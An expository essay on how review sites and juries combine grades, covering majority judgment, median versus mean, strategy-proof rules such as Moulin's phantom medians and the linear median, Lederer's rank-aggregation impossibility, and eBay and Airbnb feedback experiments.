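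Their framework also depends on judges using grades in the same way. Suppose Anna gives X a 3 and Y a 4, Ben gives them 2 and 1, and Carla gives them 5 and 2. X has the higher median, 3 to 2. If all three keep their preferences but use the stars differently, Anna might give 1 and 5, Ben 2 and 1, and Carla 5 and 4. Y then leads by 4 to 2. Balinski and Laraki prove that no continuous grading rule prevents such reversals when each judge can stretch the scale separately. They identify this result with the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings satisfies a few mild conditions. Review sites face this problem because lenient and severe guests use the same five stars.

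### The majority grade and the majority ranking

There are as many order functions as raters, so a method must choose one. Balinski and Laraki choose the median, following an argument that the statistician Francis Galton made in 1907. He argued that more than half of the raters would oppose any other grade as either too high or too low. With an even number of raters, they use the lower median.

When the number of judges is even, Balinski and Laraki choose the lower of the two middle grades because it rewards agreement. If four judges give one candidate 5, 5, 1 and 1 and all give another candidate 3, the second candidate ranks higher on the lower middle grade, 3 to 1, but would rank below the first on the upper one, 3 to 5. They call this median the majority grade.

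On a short scale, many candidates share a majority grade. To rank them, Balinski and Laraki remove one copy of that grade from each tied candidate's list and compare the majority grades of the remaining grades. They repeat this until the candidates differ. Two candidates remain tied only if their lists are identical. This procedure, the majority ranking, is the core of the voting method they call majority judgment.

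For example, Balinski and Laraki, in *Judge : Don't Vote!*, print the marks that nine judges gave in the men's short programme at the 2001 Four Continents Championships. Three skaters have the same median mark.

| Skater | Scores, highest to lowest | Mean | Majority grade | Next majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie | 11.1, 11.1, 11.1, 10.8, 10.8, 10.8, 10.6, 10.5, 10.5 | 10.81 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
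| Honda | 11.2, 11.0, 10.9, 10.9, 10.8, 10.7, 10.4, 10.3, 10.3 | 10.72 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Weiss | 11.1, 10.9, 10.9, 10.9, 10.8, 10.6, 10.6, 10.4, 10.4 | 10.73 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Tamura | 11.6, 11.0, 10.8, 10.8, 10.7, 10.6, 10.4, 10.1, 9.8 | 10.64 | 10.7 | not needed |

Removing one 10.8 from each of the three tied lists separates them. The majority ranking puts Honda ahead of Weiss, while the mean puts Weiss ahead by a hundredth of a point.

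The competition used a third method, which turned each judge's marks into a rank order and counted how many judges placed one skater above another. Five of the nine judges preferred Honda to Weiss, six preferred Weiss to Tamura, and five preferred Tamura to Honda. Majority preferences that form a cycle like this are a classic problem with comparing candidates in pairs, and they cannot arise when each skater's result depends only on that skater's own grades.

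A review site could break ties between medians in the same way, instead of sorting tied hotels by their number of reviews. But Balinski and Laraki define the majority ranking for competitors with the same number of grades, so a site would need a further convention to compare a hotel with 40 reviews and one with 4,000, such as repeating the shorter list until the lengths match.

### What the median gives up

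The median's stability under relabelling comes with a drawback when groups merge. Suppose two groups of three people rate restaurants X and Y.

| | Grades for X | Grades for Y | Median of X | Median of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Group two | 1, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Both together | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 4 |

Both groups put X ahead, but together they put Y ahead. *Consistency* rules this out by requiring the combined group to keep any order that two separate groups agree on. Sums always satisfy it, because two larger totals add up to a larger total. In this example, Y has the higher sum in each group (9 to 7 and 13 to 11) and therefore in the combined group.

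The mean satisfies consistency only if both hotels have equally many ratings in each group. Suppose hotel X averages 4.2 from 90 business travellers and 4.8 from 10 families, while Y averages 4.0 from 10 business travellers and 4.7 from 90 families. X has the higher average in both groups, but Y has the higher overall average, 4.63 to 4.26, because most of its ratings come from families, who rate both hotels higher. Consistency is therefore a weaker reason to prefer the mean on a review site than in an election.

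A related failure is that people can get a worse result by taking part. *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (Laslier, 2018) adapts an example in which eleven friends choose between two restaurants, and two of them are late. The nine who are present give A a median of "quite good" and B a median of "acceptable", so they choose A. The latecomers then rate A "excellent" and B "very good". With eleven ballots, A's median is still "quite good" but B's rises to "good", so the group switches to B, even though both latecomers prefer A.

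Even if they give both restaurants the same grade, they can still decide the winner. If they rate both "excellent", B wins, and if they rate both "acceptable", A wins. This violates separability, so the median falls outside Macé's additive family. Adding a pair of high grades to each list pushes its median up by an amount that depends on the grades next to it. B's list has a gap just above its middle and A's does not, so the high grades raise B's median more.

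A new rating at or above a hotel's current median never lowers that median. The participation failure can occur only when the same person rates both rivals. Most reviewers submit a single review, so the failure matters much more in a jury or an election than on a travel site.

### The dispute over majority judgment

Felsenthal and Machover (2008) published an early critique, *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, and Laslier counts them among several authors who had catalogued the method's paradoxes. In Laslier's most striking example, 101 voters grade A and B out of 20. Fifty give A 20 and B 11, fifty give A 9 and B 0, and the last gives A 9 and B 10. A hundred voters prefer A, each by 9 points, but A's median grade is 9 and B's is 10, so B wins.

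In this example, the hundred voters have strong feelings and the single voter has a weak one. Laslier points out that the result therefore cannot be excused as a case of a lukewarm majority overriding a minority with strong feelings, a well-known weakness of majority rule. He argues that choosing the best median amounts to finding the half of the voters who are easiest to satisfy and making the least satisfied member of that half as happy as possible, so the other half has no influence.

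He illustrates the point with voters spread along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, who grade candidates by how close they stand to them. If 49 per cent of voters are spread evenly over the left half and 51 per cent over the right half, the candidate who beats all others in head-to-head votes stands near the centre, at about 0.51. The candidate with the best median grade stands at about 0.75, in the middle of the right-wing voters. If the percentages were reversed, that candidate would stand at about 0.25.

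Balinski (2019), in *Réponse à des critiques du jugement majoritaire*, replied that Laslier's description of the method was itself strange and that the paradoxes were only supposed ones. The main defence is in his earlier work with Laraki, which argues that a majority should decide what grade each candidate deserves, and that the order should follow from the grades. Counting who prefers whom can produce cycles, as it did with the skaters, so they don't accept it as the standard for judging a method. The two approaches also disagree less often than Laslier's example suggests. When opinion is polarised, so that the voters who like A more are those who like B less, the same middle voter determines both candidates' median grades, and with an odd number of voters the majority's favourite wins.

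That is a reasonable answer to the charge of ignoring majorities, at least for a jury that shares a standard. Consistency is harder to dismiss. Macé reports that Balinski and Laraki themselves proved that consistency leads to rules that add points. Because they reject such rules, they must give up consistency. Yet their 2007 article relies on it to argue that a candidate who beats every rival head to head should not always win. They can hardly use the condition against a rival method and then call it unimportant when their own method violates it.

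Comparing the worst grades first avoids both problems. This rule satisfies separability, and its ranking depends only on the order of the grades, so recoding the labels cannot change it. But a hotel with a single 1 ranks below any rival with equally many ratings whose worst grade is a 2, however good its other ratings are.

### When the scale changes the grades

Both theories take the grades as given, but in practice the grades people give also depend on the scale. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, measured this effect during the first round of the 2017 French presidential election. They invited voters at four polling stations to vote again under experimental rules after casting their official ballot. In Strasbourg, 1,016 people took part, and each received one of four scales at random. Two scales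 had three grades (0 to 2, or −1 to 1) and two had four (0 to 3, or −1 to 2). A blank counted as the lowest grade on every scale, and this rule was printed on the ballot.

For evaluative voting, the scales 0 to 2 and −1 to 1 are equivalent, because subtracting 1 from every grade lowers every candidate's average by 1. The table gives the average grades, with 1 added back for the scales that start at −1.

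| Candidate | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Asselineau | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

With three grades, Mélenchon leads when the lowest grade is 0 and Hamon leads when it is −1. Hamon's rise is statistically significant, but the gap between the two is small, each column is based on about 250 ballots, and Mélenchon leads on both four-grade scales. The participants were volunteers and did not represent France, so the reversal does not show who would have won the election. The gains of little-known candidates such as Asselineau and Cheminade are more reliable, since they appear with both three and four grades. Voters who did not support these candidates gave them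 the lowest grade when it was 0, but many avoided it when it was −1. Le Pen's opponents gave her the lowest grade in both cases.

A median would not prevent this. Language-consistency concerns grades translated after the vote, whereas these voters chose different grades because the labels differed. Balinski and Laraki accept that wording matters and that two languages with the same number of grades can produce different rankings. When they tried a five-word scale at a wine competition near Bordeaux in 2006, the judges used just three of the words for 97 per cent of their grades.

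The length of the scale also affects how much influence each voter has. Baujard and colleagues compared two scales in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, a town in Normandy. On the scale from 0 to 3, 83.5 per cent of voters used the full range, compared with 65 per cent on the scale from 0 to 5. On the longer scale, a voter who only gives grades from 0 to 3 can put at most three points between two candidates, while one who uses the whole scale can put five. Their influence differs even though the rule treats their ballots alike, as anonymity requires. Guests who never give a hotel fewer than three stars limit their influence on the mean in the same way.

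### Thresholds and badges

Some of the badges that sites award amount to order functions. The lower median of a hotel's ratings is at least 4 exactly when more than half of them are 4 or 5. Similarly, if a site awards a badge to hotels where at least 90 per cent of ratings are 4 or 5, a hotel with 50 ratings gets it when its 45th-highest rating is at least 4. Such a badge depends only on the order of the grades, so recoding the top grade from 5 to 8 doesn't change which hotels get it.

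Other badges combine several measures, such as the number of sales and the percentage of positive feedback. A theorem from work on distributive justice describes them well. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) studies the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. In its model, each person has a level on each of several scales, such as health and education, and a rule gives each person a 1 for "enough" or a 0 for "not enough". The formal result also applies to sellers, with a seller's record in place of a person's living conditions, but the arguments about what people are owed do not.

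They impose three conditions. *Isotony* means that a better record never gets a lower grade. *Separability*, used here in a different sense from Macé's, means that one person's grade does not depend on anybody else's record. *Symmetry* means that the same record gets the same grade whoever holds it. A yes/no rule that passes some records and fails others meets all three conditions exactly when it works by thresholds. Such a rule has a list of minimum records, none of them better than another on every scale, and passes any record that matches or exceeds at least one of them.

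By separability and symmetry, the grade depends on the record alone. By isotony, any record at least as good as a passing record also passes. Because the model has finitely many levels, some passing records cannot be lowered on any scale without failing, and these are the thresholds.

A marketplace could give its badge to sellers with at least 100 sales and 98 per cent positive feedback, or at least 1,000 sales and 95 per cent. This rule satisfies all the conditions even though it has two standards, because any seller can qualify by either one. A badge for the top tenth of sellers fails separability, because a seller can lose it when others improve. Basili and colleagues exclude a similar rule from ethics, under which a person has enough unless someone else has at least as much of everything and more of something. A badge with lower requirements for long-standing members breaks symmetry,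 unless the site counts years of membership as part of the record.

The theorem does not determine where the thresholds should lie, and any choice of thresholds limits trade-offs. With the two standards above, a seller with 100 sales and 98 per cent gets the badge, while one with 900 sales and 97 per cent does not. An additive score would let the 800 extra sales make up for the missing percentage point.

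## Raters who exaggerate to move the score

Suppose five guests have rated a hotel and their ratings average 4. A sixth guest thinks the score should be 3. If she gives the hotel a 3, the mean falls to 3.83, but if she gives it a 1, the mean falls to 3.5, which is closer to the score she wants. Garcin and colleagues use this case to show that averaging gives raters a reason to misreport.

If a hotel has n earlier ratings with mean M, a guest who wants to make the mean t would have to report t + n(t − M). For example, if five earlier ratings have a mean of 4 and she wants 3, the formula gives 3 + 5 × (3 − 4) = −2, so her best available rating is 1. Because the formula multiplies her disagreement by n, even a mild critic of a hotel with many ratings does best to give the lowest rating. After 100 ratings with a mean of 4, a guest who wants 3.95 would have to report −1.05, so her best rating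 is also 1. Most sites show the current mean, so guests know whether to exaggerate upward or downward before they rate.

Garcin and colleagues believe that this kind of manipulation causes much of the bias in online ratings, but they do not test the idea. Extreme ratings also have a simpler explanation, since people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review. One guest's rating barely moves the mean of a long list of ratings, so many guests may not bother to exaggerate.

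### Single-peaked raters and the median

Whether a rule rewards exaggeration depends on what raters want. The standard assumption is that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each rater has one favourite final score and, on either side of it, likes scores less the further away they are. A guest whose favourite is 3 must prefer 4 to 5 and 2 to 1, but she may prefer 2 to 4 or 4 to 2.

An aggregation function is strategy-proof if no rater can get a final score she likes better by reporting anything other than her favourite, whatever the others report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if raters can have any preferences and at least three results are possible, the only strategy-proof functions are dictatorships, in which one fixed rater's favourite always wins.

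When an odd number of raters have single-peaked preferences, the median of their reports is strategy-proof, meaning none of them can get a score they prefer by lying.

- If her favourite is m, she already has what she wants.
- If her favourite is below m, any other report at or below m leaves the median where it is. A report above m either changes nothing or raises the median, which takes it further from her favourite.
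- If her favourite is above m, the same argument applies in the other direction.

Suppose the hotel's first five ratings were 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The lower median of all six ratings, meaning the lower of the two middle ones, is 4 whether the sixth guest reports 3 or 1. The proof also works for the lower median of any even number of ratings, but not for the average of the two middle ratings, which spreadsheets use as the median. If two guests want scores of 2 and 4 and report them honestly, that average is 3, and the first guest can lower it to 2.5 by reporting 1 instead.

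The mode is not strategy-proof. Suppose the ratings so far are 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, and a sixth guest wants a score of 2. If she reports 2, the mode stays at 5. If she lies and reports 3, then 3 and 5 tie with three ratings each, and the score drops to 3 because Garcin and colleagues break ties downwards. She is compromising, like a voter who abandons a hopeless candidate for a tolerable one. Breaking ties upwards would not prevent this, because the same lie would then work when the earlier ratings are 3, 3, 5 and 5.

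A strategy-proof rule gives raters no incentive to misreport the score they want, but that score may have nothing to do with the hotel's quality. A rival owner who wants the score to be 1 has single-peaked preferences with a peak at 1, and he reports them truthfully by giving a 1. The median also carries no penalty for lying. A guest who wants 3 when the median is 4 gets the same result from a 3 as from a 1, so she has no incentive either to lie or to be honest. Some schemes therefore pay raters for honest reports.

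The median resists exaggeration by groups as well as by individuals, as Balinski and Laraki note for all order functions. A group can lower the median only if at least one member's favourite score is at or above it, and that member would be worse off with a lower median.

### Moulin's theorem

The median is not the only strategy-proof rule for single-peaked raters, although Garcin and colleagues write that the economist Hervé Moulin proved it was. A rule that returns the lowest rating is also strategy-proof. Only the rater who gave the lowest rating can raise the score, and it is already the score she prefers. The other raters can only lower it, and it is already too low for them. A rule that gives every hotel a 4 is strategy-proof too, but it ignores the ratings.

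Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that use only the raters' favourite scores and treat all raters alike. With n raters, such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it returns the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed values, which he called phantom voters. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that using only favourite scores is a mild restriction, because every strategy-proof rule whose possible results form an unbroken range satisfies it.

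If we also require efficiency, meaning that no other score would please every rater more, n − 1 phantoms are enough. With three raters and a scale from 1 to 5, the positions of two phantoms determine the rule.

| Phantoms | Final score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | the lowest rating |
| 1 and 5 | the plain median |
| 5 and 5 | the highest rating |
| 3 and 3 | 3, unless all the ratings lie on one side of it, in which case the rating closest to 3 |

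A median with phantoms is still strategy-proof, because phantoms act like raters who never change their reports. Each real rater still faces an ordinary median, so the three-case argument applies. A site can therefore add imaginary ratings to a median, as many sites do with a mean, without giving anyone a reason to lie. With ten imaginary 4s, a café would keep a score of 4 until it had eleven 5s.

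The harder half of the theorem is proving that no other rules qualify. Suppose a strategy-proof rule gives a hotel 4, and a guest who reported 3 changes her report to 1. The score cannot rise, because a guest whose true favourite score was 1 would do better by reporting 3. It cannot fall either, because some guest whose favourite was 3 would prefer the lower score and could get it by reporting 1. So we can move every report below the final score to the bottom of the scale, and every report above it to the top, without changing the result.

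The rule is therefore fully determined by its results on extreme reports. Since it treats raters alike, each of these results depends only on how many raters are at the top. That number runs from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 results, which are the phantoms. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to derive Moulin's theorem and several later versions of it.

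The step showing that the score cannot fall relies on allowing raters to dislike errors in one direction more than the other. If all raters care only about distance, so that a guest who wants 3 finds 2 and 4 equally bad, more rules become strategy-proof. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that these additional rules are Moulin's medians with certain jumps added.

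Rounding can give raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose that guests report 3, 3.4 and 4.5, and the site rounds the median to the nearest whole star, giving 3. The middle guest is satisfied with this if she only wants the score to be as close as possible to 3.4. But if she prefers a score that is too high to one that is too low, she can report 3.6 and get a 4.

A group can use the same approach to choose the thresholds in a pass-or-fail rule. Basili and colleagues prove that simple majority voting by an odd number of people is strategy-proof when their preferences over the possible sets of thresholds are single-peaked.

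### A strategy-proof substitute for the mean

Phantoms can also bring a median close to the mean. Suppose three raters report 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and we add four evenly spaced phantoms at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The seven values in order are 0, 0.2, 1/3, 2/3, 0.9, 1 and 1. Their median is 2/3, which is close to the raters' mean of 0.7 and far from their plain median of 0.9.

With n raters, the phantoms are at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. One can also compute the result without them, as the largest score y for which at least a share y of the raters reported y or more. In the example, two thirds of the raters reported 2/3 or more. Similarly, the h-index is the largest h for which at least h of an author's papers have h or more citations each.

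The rule gives 3.4 to the hotel rated 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and 4.0 to the one rated 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. Like the mean, it ranks the second hotel higher, while the median ranks the first higher.

Andrew Jennings first proposed the rule, under the name "linear median", in an unpublished doctoral thesis, and other researchers later rediscovered it. The rule is proportional, meaning that if every rater reports either 0 or 1, the final score equals the share who reported 1. Jennings and colleagues prove that the linear median is the only rule that is both strategy-proof and proportional. This follows from the argument about extreme reports. Each phantom is the final score when k of the n raters report the top grade and the rest report the bottom one, and proportionality sets that score at k/n.

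The same rule appears in other fields. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) studies voters who divide a budget between several uses. With two uses, each proposal is a single number between 0 and 1, and the linear median is the only continuous rule that is strategy-proof and proportional. This holds even if the voters' preferences come from a narrower class than the single-peaked ones. Continuity excludes the jumps that Massó and Moreno de Barreda found.

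*Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021) studies where to put a public facility on a street of length 1 when everyone wants it near home. One of its fairness conditions is that if a share s of the people live at the same point, the facility must be within a distance of 1 − s from them. The plain median violates this condition when the reports are 0, 1 and 1, because it returns 1 and the person at 0 should be at most 2/3 away. The linear median returns 2/3, and it is the only strategy-proof rule that always satisfies the condition.

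For any list of favourites, the linear median also gives the same score that the mean would give if every rater exaggerated as well as possible. If the three raters with favourites of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 are scored by the plain mean, the first reports 0 and the other two report 1, which makes the mean 2/3, the same as the linear median. None of them can gain by changing their report, because each is already at the end of the scale. A site whose raters are all strategic could therefore switch from the mean to the linear median without changing any score, and it would then have honest ratings to publish.

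When raters are honest, the two rules can differ by up to a quarter of the scale, or one star on a scale from 1 to 5. If half the guests give a hotel 5 and half give it 3, the mean is 4 and the linear median is 3. Jennings and colleagues show that the mean always minimises the total squared distance to the raters' favourites, but it is not strategy-proof. If the favourites are independent and spread evenly over the scale, the linear median does best on average among strategy-proof rules. Real star ratings are not spread evenly, so that result is only a rough guide for a review site.

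### Why juries should use the middle grade

Balinski and Laraki's result is narrower than Moulin's. They call a method strategy-proof-in-grading if a judge who graded above the final grade cannot raise it by changing her grade, and a judge who graded below it cannot lower it. They prove that, among methods that meet their basic conditions, only the order functions, which return the k-th highest grade, have this property.

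One of those conditions, that the final grade must rise whenever every judge's grade rises, excludes most of Moulin's rules, because a phantom inside the scale can keep the final grade fixed. Under the linear median, for example, the grades 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 give 2/3, and so do 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. Jennings and colleagues confirm that this strict monotonicity allows phantoms only at the two ends of the scale, so only the order functions remain.

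A jury might reasonably drop this condition. Jennings did so in his thesis, *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, because strategy-proof rules can then deal better with polarised judges. Suppose that five of nine judges give a performance 10 and the other four give it 0. The median is 10, but it drops to 0 if one of the five switches sides, while the linear median only falls from 5.6 to 4.4. However, because its phantoms sit at particular numbers, the linear median is not immune to relabelling the grades, as the order functions are.

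Judges may also have motives that no theorist can model, such as helping a friend. Balinski and Laraki mention a judge who tried to manipulate the pairs figure skating result at the 2002 Olympics. They therefore count how many judges could change the final grade, without assuming what the judges want. For each method, they add the number of judges who could raise the grade to the number who could lower it, and take the largest possible total. With nine judges, this total is 18 for the mean, because every judge may be able to do both. It is 10 for an order function, and no method that meets their conditions has a lower total.

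All the order functions score the same on this measure, but they differ in which judges can raise the result and which can lower it. If the result is the highest of nine grades, all nine judges can raise it and only one can lower it. If it is the median, five can raise it and five can lower it.

Suppose a judge wants to cheat but the organisers do not know in which direction. If the final grade is the highest one given, a judge who wants to raise it can always do so. If it is the median, the chance that the judge can move it is 5/9 in either direction. Balinski and Laraki prove that only methods based on the middle grades minimise the cheat's worst-case chance of success. If the organisers knew that judges would only try to raise the result, the lowest grade would be a better choice, since only one judge could raise it. But then a single hostile judge could ruin any competitor.

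Many juries drop the highest and lowest grades and average the rest, which only partly limits the effect of exaggeration. With grades of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, the trimmed mean is 3.67. The judge who gave the 3 can lower the mean to 3.33 by giving a 1 instead, because the 2 then counts in place of the 3. Repeatedly dropping the extremes until only the middle is left gives the median.

### Raters who care about the order

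These results all assume that a rater cares about one score at a time. Someone who wants hotel A to rank above hotel B has no fixed favourite score for either. She is happy for B to have a 3 if A has a 4, but not if A has a 2.

Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading method that meets their conditions is strategy-proof for judges who care about the order in this way. Suppose five judges give these grades.

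| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Judge 1 prefers A, but B is ahead. If she changes her grade for B from 4 to 1, B's median falls to 2 and A wins.

When B is ahead of A, a judge who prefers A can do at most one of two things under an order function: raise A's final grade or lower B's. She can raise A's only if she graded A no higher than its final grade, and lower B's only if she graded B no lower than its final grade. If both were true, she would have graded B above A and would not want to reverse the order. Under the mean, she can do both. With five judges, changing her honest grades of 4 for A and 3 for B to 5 and 1 moves the gap by 0.6 points in A's favor. Balinski and Laraki show that only the order functions have this partial protection.

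Breaking ties between medians by the number of reviews can also give raters a reason to withhold a review. If a guest thinks that a hotel deserves a 2, an honest rating may leave its median unchanged but move it up the ranking by adding to its review count, so the guest would do better not to review it.

The majority ranking, which compares the grades that remain after removing the median, has a different weakness. If hotel X has ratings of 4, 4 and 3 and hotel Y has 4, 4 and 2, X ranks higher. The guest who gave X the 3 can move X below Y by giving it a 1 instead.

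### Raters who submit whole rankings

Perhaps a site could avoid these problems by asking for rankings and combining those. The best-known method is the Kemeny rule. It defines the distance between two rankings as the number of pairs of items they put in opposite orders, and returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. It is natural to assume that voters also want the result to be as close as possible to their own ranking by this measure.

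Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, gives an example with five voters who rank the items a, b, c and d as abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The Kemeny rule returns dabc, which disagrees with the fourth voter's ranking, bcda, on four of the six pairs. If she swaps her top two items and submits cbda, the rule returns cdab, which disagrees with her true ranking on only three pairs.

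Lederer proves that replacing the Kemeny rule does not solve the problem in general, if the new rule must treat all voters alike and rank x above y whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategy-proof with at least five items and an even number of voters, or with four items and a number of voters divisible by four. With three items or fewer, the Kemeny rule itself is strategy-proof.

The proof relied mostly on computers. With five items and two voters, there are 120 possible rankings and 14,400 pairs of ballots. Lederer wrote the requirements as a single logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a program showed in less than a minute that the formula cannot be satisfied. A second calculation covered four items and four voters.

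Two short arguments extend these cases to more items and more voters. If a strategy-proof rule existed for more than five items, it would also work for five, because voters could all rank the extra items last in the same order. If one existed for a multiple of the original number of voters, copying each ballot would give a rule for the original number. The proof assistant Isabelle, which checks every step of a mathematical argument, has verified the whole theorem.

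Odd numbers of voters are partly an exception. With four items and three or five voters, some rules meet all the requirements. With five or more items and an odd number of voters, three or more, Lederer proves impossibility only under a stronger condition, which requires a rule to rank x above y whenever all voters but one do. Common rules satisfy that condition once there are enough voters.

The weakness is unavoidable but could be small, so Lederer also measured how much a voter can gain by lying. He counted the pairs of items that the result orders as the voter truly ranks them, and compared the count after the best lie with the count after an honest ballot. With ten items there are 45 pairs, and under the Kemeny rule a lie can multiply the count by at least 35 in the worst case. A rule that sorts items by the worst position any voter gives them limits the factor to 8. Rules that award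 points for each position have no limit, because a lie can raise the count from zero. These are worst cases, and Lederer does not estimate how often they occur.

His theorem is about ballots that rank every item, but collecting grades instead would not get around it. Suppose that a site turned grades into a ranking and that each voter had a best set of grades to submit, whatever the others did. The site could then ask for rankings and fill in those grades for each voter. This would be a strategy-proof way to combine rankings, so for the numbers of items and voters that the theorem covers, it would have to treat voters unequally or override a unanimous preference. The argument applies to a jury that grades every skater, but not to a traveller who reviews one hotel and cares only about its score. The median still gives that traveller no reason to exaggerate.

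## Retaliation, silence and incentives in marketplace feedback

A strategy-proof rule can stop raters from exaggerating, but it cannot recover a complaint that nobody made. A buyer who has had a bad experience may fear that the seller will retaliate, or may not want to damage someone's livelihood. Many others don't bother to leave feedback. These missing complaints change the profile of ratings before a site aggregates it.

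### Sellers who hit back

Until spring 2007, eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately. Whoever rated second could therefore respond to the first rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied 700,000 transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. Sellers rated 87 per cent of the buyers who had already rated them, but only 51 per cent of those who had not.

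When buyer and seller rated each other, the correlation between their ratings was 0.35 if the buyer rated second and 0.88 if the seller did. Shared dissatisfaction, over a broken parcel for example, would not explain this difference because it would produce the same correlation in either order. In the 4,924 transactions where both ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, the seller rated second more than 85 per cent of the time. Sellers who returned a negative rating typically did so within a day. In about 460,000 pairs of ratings, only 357 sellers complained about a buyer who had rated them positively.

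Buyers learned to be careful about complaining. More than 70 per cent of those who complained and still received a positive rating had waited until the seller had rated them. Other dissatisfied buyers probably stayed silent. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21 per cent of eBay transactions, but in one American sample only 1.4 per cent of buyers' ratings were not positive.

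The habit of answering in kind that led to retaliation also got good trades recorded, because many sellers praised a buyer and then asked for praise in return. A site that prevented retaliation might therefore lose reviews. When RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, began hiding ratings until both sides had submitted theirs, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers also received fewer ratings, and the average rating hardly changed.

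Bolton and colleagues also built a laboratory market, in which one seller and three bidders traded in each of 60 rounds and the seller could cheat after receiving payment. Redesigning the feedback to limit retaliation made it more accurate and led to more trust and more efficient trade. eBay adopted one of their two proposals in 2007, letting buyers add detailed ratings that sellers could not trace. In 2008 it restricted sellers to leaving only positive feedback for buyers. Tadelis reports in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that buyers' satisfaction rose after the 2008 change. Sellers did not leave the site any faster, so satisfaction probably rose because existing sellers tried harder.

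### Hidden reviews on Airbnb

eBay changed its rules for everyone at once, so other changes at the time could have affected the results. Airbnb ran a randomised experiment in May and June 2014. For some hosts and their guests, the site published each review as soon as it came in. For the others, it hid reviews until both sides had written one or the time for reviewing had run out.

Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that hiding the reviews lowered the share of five-star ratings by guests from 74 to 73 per cent and raised the share of guests' reviews with negative text from 13 to 14 per cent. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that one-star ratings from guests fell by 31 per cent, which suggests that many of them had been revenge for a host's bad review. Guests wrote 2 per cent more reviews and hosts 10 per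 cent more, partly because they had to write a review to see the other side's.

These changes were small and did not help guests choose better. Guests in the hidden-review group booked no more trips afterwards than the others, and Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, which arises when buyers cannot tell bad offers from good ones. Retaliation therefore explains little of why most Airbnb ratings are five stars.

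Guests' silence explains more of the high ratings than retaliation does. In another experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who had gone many days without writing a review. The offer increased the review rate by 70 per cent and lowered the share of five-star ratings by eight percentage points. So the guests who reviewed only because of the coupon had been less happy than those who would have reviewed without it.

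Paying for reviews did not improve the market either. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) studied an experiment in which Airbnb offered coupons for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. Transaction quality at these listings fell. Reviews written for a coupon may be a weaker guide to quality than reviews guests volunteer.

### Counting silence

If unhappy customers tend to stay silent, a site can treat silence as evidence. Tadelis describes a study he and Chris Nosko did with eBay's internal data on nearly two million sellers and more than 15 million transactions between 2011 and 2014. The sellers' average percentage of positive feedback was 99.3 and the median was 100, yet buyers complained to customer service three times as often as they left negative feedback.

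Nosko and Tadelis proposed the "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all their transactions, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales and received no negative ratings, but one has 80 positive ratings and the other has 40. Both are 100 per cent positive, but their effective percentages are 80 and 40. Across the eBay sellers, the new measure averaged 64 and varied much more than the ordinary percentage.

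Two results suggest that the extra variation reflects quality. Buyers who bought from sellers with a higher effective percentage were more likely to buy on eBay again. When eBay moved such sellers up the search results for a random sample of buyers, those buyers also returned more often than other buyers. The measure worked while it was hidden from buyers and sellers, who could not calculate it because eBay does not publish the number of sales. If eBay displayed it, sellers would have a strong reason to pester customers who leave no feedback to praise them.

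A laboratory experiment shows that a reputation system works less well when it cannot record bad experiences. Keser and Späth (2020), in *The Value of Bad Ratings*, had 300 people play a trust game for 20 rounds. In each round, an investor could send up to ten units of money to a partner, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to send back. The investor could then rate the partner or give no rating, and later investors saw the totals. In some groups, investors could give both positive and negative ratings, while in others they could give only positive or only negative ones.

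| Ratings allowed | Average investment | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 7.04 | 51% |
| Positive only | 6.07 | 46% |
| Negative only | 7.11 | 52% |

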